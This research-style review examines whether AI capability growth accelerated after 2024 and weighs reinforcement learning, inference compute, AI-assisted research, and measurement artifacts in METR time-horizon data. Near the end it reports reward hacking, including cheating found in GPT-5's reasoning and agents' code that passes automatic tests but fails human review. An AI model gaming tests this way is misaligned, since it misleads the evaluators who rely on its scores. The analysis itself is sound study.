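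Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Across METR's horizons, the capabilities index and an index of math benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, but several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well. Epoch AI also cautions that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more inference compute arrived within a few months of each other.

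### Faster progress where programs can check the answers

RL is easiest to use where a program can check the result, so it should have helped most with programming and math. Newsroom America, reporting on an article in MIT Technology Review, says that it did, and that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in ability at one point in time, but attributing it to RL would also require evidence that the gap widened as the use of RL grew.

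Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for "messiness", which includes unclear goals, scarce resources and changing surroundings, and found little difference in the rate of progress between messier and cleaner tasks. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but on tasks under an hour their success rate rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This is weak evidence against the RL view, because even the messier tasks were not very messy. None scored above 8 out of 16, while Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" at least 9. A program also graded every task, so all of them were the kind of work that suits RL.

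Epoch AI found acceleration on every measure except WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Programs can check WeirdML answers too, so the result seems to count against RL as the explanation. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on WeirdML's setup, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That may be right, but the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so the analysis could have missed a real speedup.

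### What the RL view predicted

Some people who believed in RL's power thought that developers' rapid expansion of it might bring eight-hour horizons by the summer of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, fell well short, even by METR's later TH1.1 measurement of 3 hours 34 minutes. One calculation that month put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Growth was about 50% faster than before, but no model had leapt ahead despite much more RL. The 2025 data could also be read as a single jump with o3 in April, followed by growth near the old rate.

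These figures limit how much RL can have sped up the trend in that period, but not how much of the growth came from RL. If the gains from pretraining were shrinking as those from RL grew, RL could have produced most of the new growth while the horizon lengthened only a little faster than before.

After METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, some forecasters estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and credited the expansion of RL, but they did not expect that pace to last. While RL uses 1% of training computation, a developer can increase it tenfold by raising its share to 10%, at little extra cost. Once RL uses half, it can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. On this reasoning, growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings by the end of that year or during 2027.

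The 2026 measurements show no slowdown yet. Doubling every seven months from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would give a horizon of about 17 hours after a year. That is less than half of the work week reported in November, though the November figure comes from a different task suite. The best score on Epoch AI's index also rose faster, from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year, compared with 12 over the previous year. The forecast could still come true in 2027.

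Continued growth does not show that RL produced it, because something else may have become the main cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with most of the extra speed probably coming from AI's contribution to research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, allows for a larger role for RL. Davidson argues that some of the recent speedup happened because progress became easier to make, and gives RL as the example.

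Developers could settle much of this by comparing versions of their models trained with different amounts of RL, but outsiders seldom see such comparisons. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the redacted material could help other developers.

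## Other explanations for the faster growth

Outsiders don't have the developers' own comparisons, so they have to judge how well other explanations fit the same evidence. Recent models use more computation on each task, and AI tools now help researchers build the next models. METR's measurements might also exaggerate the speedup, because difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with human time and because METR's tasks suit RL.

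### More computation per task

Reasoning models write far more text than earlier models, which makes them more expensive to run. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord estimated how much of their improvement comes from this extra inference compute. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic had built the newer model from the older one.

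Ord plotted scores on three benchmarks against the number of tokens the models wrote. As Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more, its scores rose along a roughly straight line on a log scale, so each doubling of the text added about the same number of points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly below that line. Ord credits RL with the gap between the older model and the line, since that gain needs no extra tokens, and credits inference compute with the rest. The gains, in percentage points, were:

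| Benchmark | Gain with equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (math) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The exact shares depend on the line Ord used. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the line must eventually bend, but Ord found that the equal-token gain was still the smaller of the two when he used S-shaped curves. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to each cause. They treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off as if it used no extra tokens, although it still wrote about twice as much as the older model. Ord's estimate corrects for this, but it covers only one pair of models from one company, and none of the three benchmarks tests long sequences of actions.

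Ord does not conclude that RL was unimportant. On MATH level 5, RL taught Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, and the older model would probably have gained much less from the same number of tokens. The 28 points therefore required both RL and the extra tokens, just as the large gain on CORE-Bench required both Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. Separating the effects of RL and longer reasoning matters more for forecasting costs than for explaining past gains, because a developer pays for RL once, while users pay for long reasoning every time.

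Ord has also asked whether rising costs help explain METR's trend. An agent's "hourly" cost is the cost of completing a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the hours a human would need. If hourly costs are rising, part of the trend reflects higher spending, which Ord compares to Formula 1 racing because it shows what is possible rather than what is practical. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising.

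Ryan Greenblatt answered in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that longer tasks naturally cost more, just as a person paid by the hour costs twice as much for a task twice as long. Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, after which each further gain in length takes disproportionately more compute. A better model extends the proportional range. On this view, only the disproportionate spending counts as inference scaling, and a rising cost per task is not evidence of it. METR's test of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code is consistent with this view, since quadrupling the token limit barely changed the horizon.

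Greenblatt illustrated the argument with invented numbers, but a later analysis of METR's data supports it. It found that the cost of an agent relative to a human, on tasks at the agent's 50% horizon, had not increased across successive frontier models. When the analysis capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months. Higher spending per hour of human work therefore cannot explain much of the growth. But computation may have increased more than spending, because it gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes a related point against Ord, that the price of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

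A different approach is to stop models from writing out their reasoning, which is called chain of thought (CoT). In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks and fitted horizons by METR's method. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of only about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with an interval of 167 to 691 days.

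If that rate applied to METR's tasks, there would have been about 2.6 doublings (interval 1.4 to 5.9) between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 6.5. The comparison is also loose because the benchmarks differ from METR's and many of the human times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. Reasoning models may also do unusually badly when forced to answer at once, which would make recent growth look slower than it was.

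Ward and colleagues say that the two trends diverge after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning. Gains from RL should appear there, but the result would be the same whether models had learned to reason better or only to reason for longer. To distinguish these explanations on METR's tasks, researchers would need to run models with different amounts of RL at the same token limits.

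### AI that helps with AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives the best evidence that AI itself has sped up progress. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

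Other ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's internal models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, though the public models alone could fit that pattern.

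METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80% figure. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

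This finding cannot explain why horizons began to grow faster in 2024, whatever the true share is. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the baseline already includes that speedup, and the assessment describes a second one.

The second speedup is hard to find in the time horizons. If each point on the index corresponds to a fixed number of doublings, progress 1.4 times as fast would shorten TH1.1's 131-day doubling time to about 94 days, and progress 1.9 times as fast would shorten it to about 69. TH2's reported doubling time is about 110 days. But TH2 uses different tasks, and a fit that includes models from before October 2025 could hide a recent change.

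AI assistance may also have contributed to the faster growth partly by improving RL. If agents help to write training tasks or find faults in RL runs, then AI research tools and RL both contribute to the resulting model. METR's 80% concerns who or what did the additional work, not which part of training the work improved.

### An uneven scale of difficulty

In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and Fithian analyzed TH1.1's 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the log of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the models. The curve is close to straight outside the flat range, and it predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight line did.

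Much of the growth in 2024 happened in the flat range. On TH1, the horizon rose from 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March to 39 minutes for o1 in December. That is 2.6 doublings, of which 2.2 were below 30 minutes.

Growth did not slow once models passed the flat range, which suggests that the flat range was not the main cause of the speedup. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. Greenblatt's yearly estimates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also show growth speeding up after the flat range.

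Another result from Nguyen and Fithian further weakens the flat range as an explanation. Their method gives each model an ability score based on its results on all the tasks, including those far from its horizon. After rescaling, these scores match the horizons on METR's chart almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's straight line apparently smooths over the flat range, so its chart tracks general ability on the suite more closely than it tracks literal horizons. If so, a faster rise on the chart means a faster rise in ability, although even such a close match over seven years could hide a modest local distortion.

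Nguyen and Fithian accept that the growth is exponential. Their corrections mostly affect models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. But they warn that the roughly straight relationship between task length and difficulty may not continue beyond the longest tasks in the data, which take people about 30 hours. Difficulty could rise more slowly or more steeply there, and the same uncertainty applies to TH2's longer tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the results become more sensitive to modelling assumptions as models approach the suite's ceiling.

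ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, tested for errors in the human times but did not change the shape of the difficulty curve. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between individuals would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every case, which is too little to explain its fall by one third, from the long-run 196 days to 131.

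ErnestScribbler describes one bias that could change the doubling time, but doesn't have the data to test for it. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, which makes the horizons of the recent models that complete them too short as well. Correcting for this would make growth look even faster.

### Tasks that a program can score

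Because programs score all the tasks in METR's main suites, the suites could show a larger speedup than a broader sample of work would. Epoch AI gives the same caveat about its own finding of acceleration, which relies heavily on programming and math.

This is a doubt about how general the speedup is, and it is consistent with RL being the cause. If RL lengthened horizons mainly on tasks with checkable answers, the effect should be largest on METR's suites. The messiness comparison by Kwa and colleagues could not test this, because it included only tasks that a program can check.

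METR came closer to such a test by having people review agents' code. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that the code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review. Automatic scoring measures only whether the program does what the tests check, but reviewers also consider whether anyone could use the result. METR warns on its web page that agents' performance drops substantially under this "holistic" scoring.

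A large gap between the two kinds of scoring does not by itself distort the growth rate. If horizons under human review were always a quarter as long, they would double just as fast. The gap would have had to widen about 3.6-fold in two years to bring the TH1.1 rate since 2023 back to the long-run rate. RL could widen it by teaching models to satisfy tests at the expense of everything else, but a comparison from a single period cannot show whether the gap widened.

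Reward hacking could inflate recent horizons more directly, because RL may teach models to hack and an undetected hack counts as a success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs for its reviewers. When METR evaluated GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. These checks make a large error less likely, but they cannot measure how many hacks go undetected.

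METR has also compared its results with benchmarks from other fields and found similar exponential growth, though with very different horizons. A critic of the METR chart, writing in Transformer, does not accept this as independent support. The critic says that annotators guessed many of the human times on the other benchmarks, that the tasks are often just as artificial, and that developers train their models aggressively for all of these benchmarks. The last complaint is compatible with the RL explanation, but it suggests that the training improved models more on benchmarks than at work.

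Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks in the November 2026 update that are harder to score automatically, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, describes the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

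To find out whether judgment has improved more slowly than programming, METR would need to give the same tasks to models from before and after the expansion of RL.
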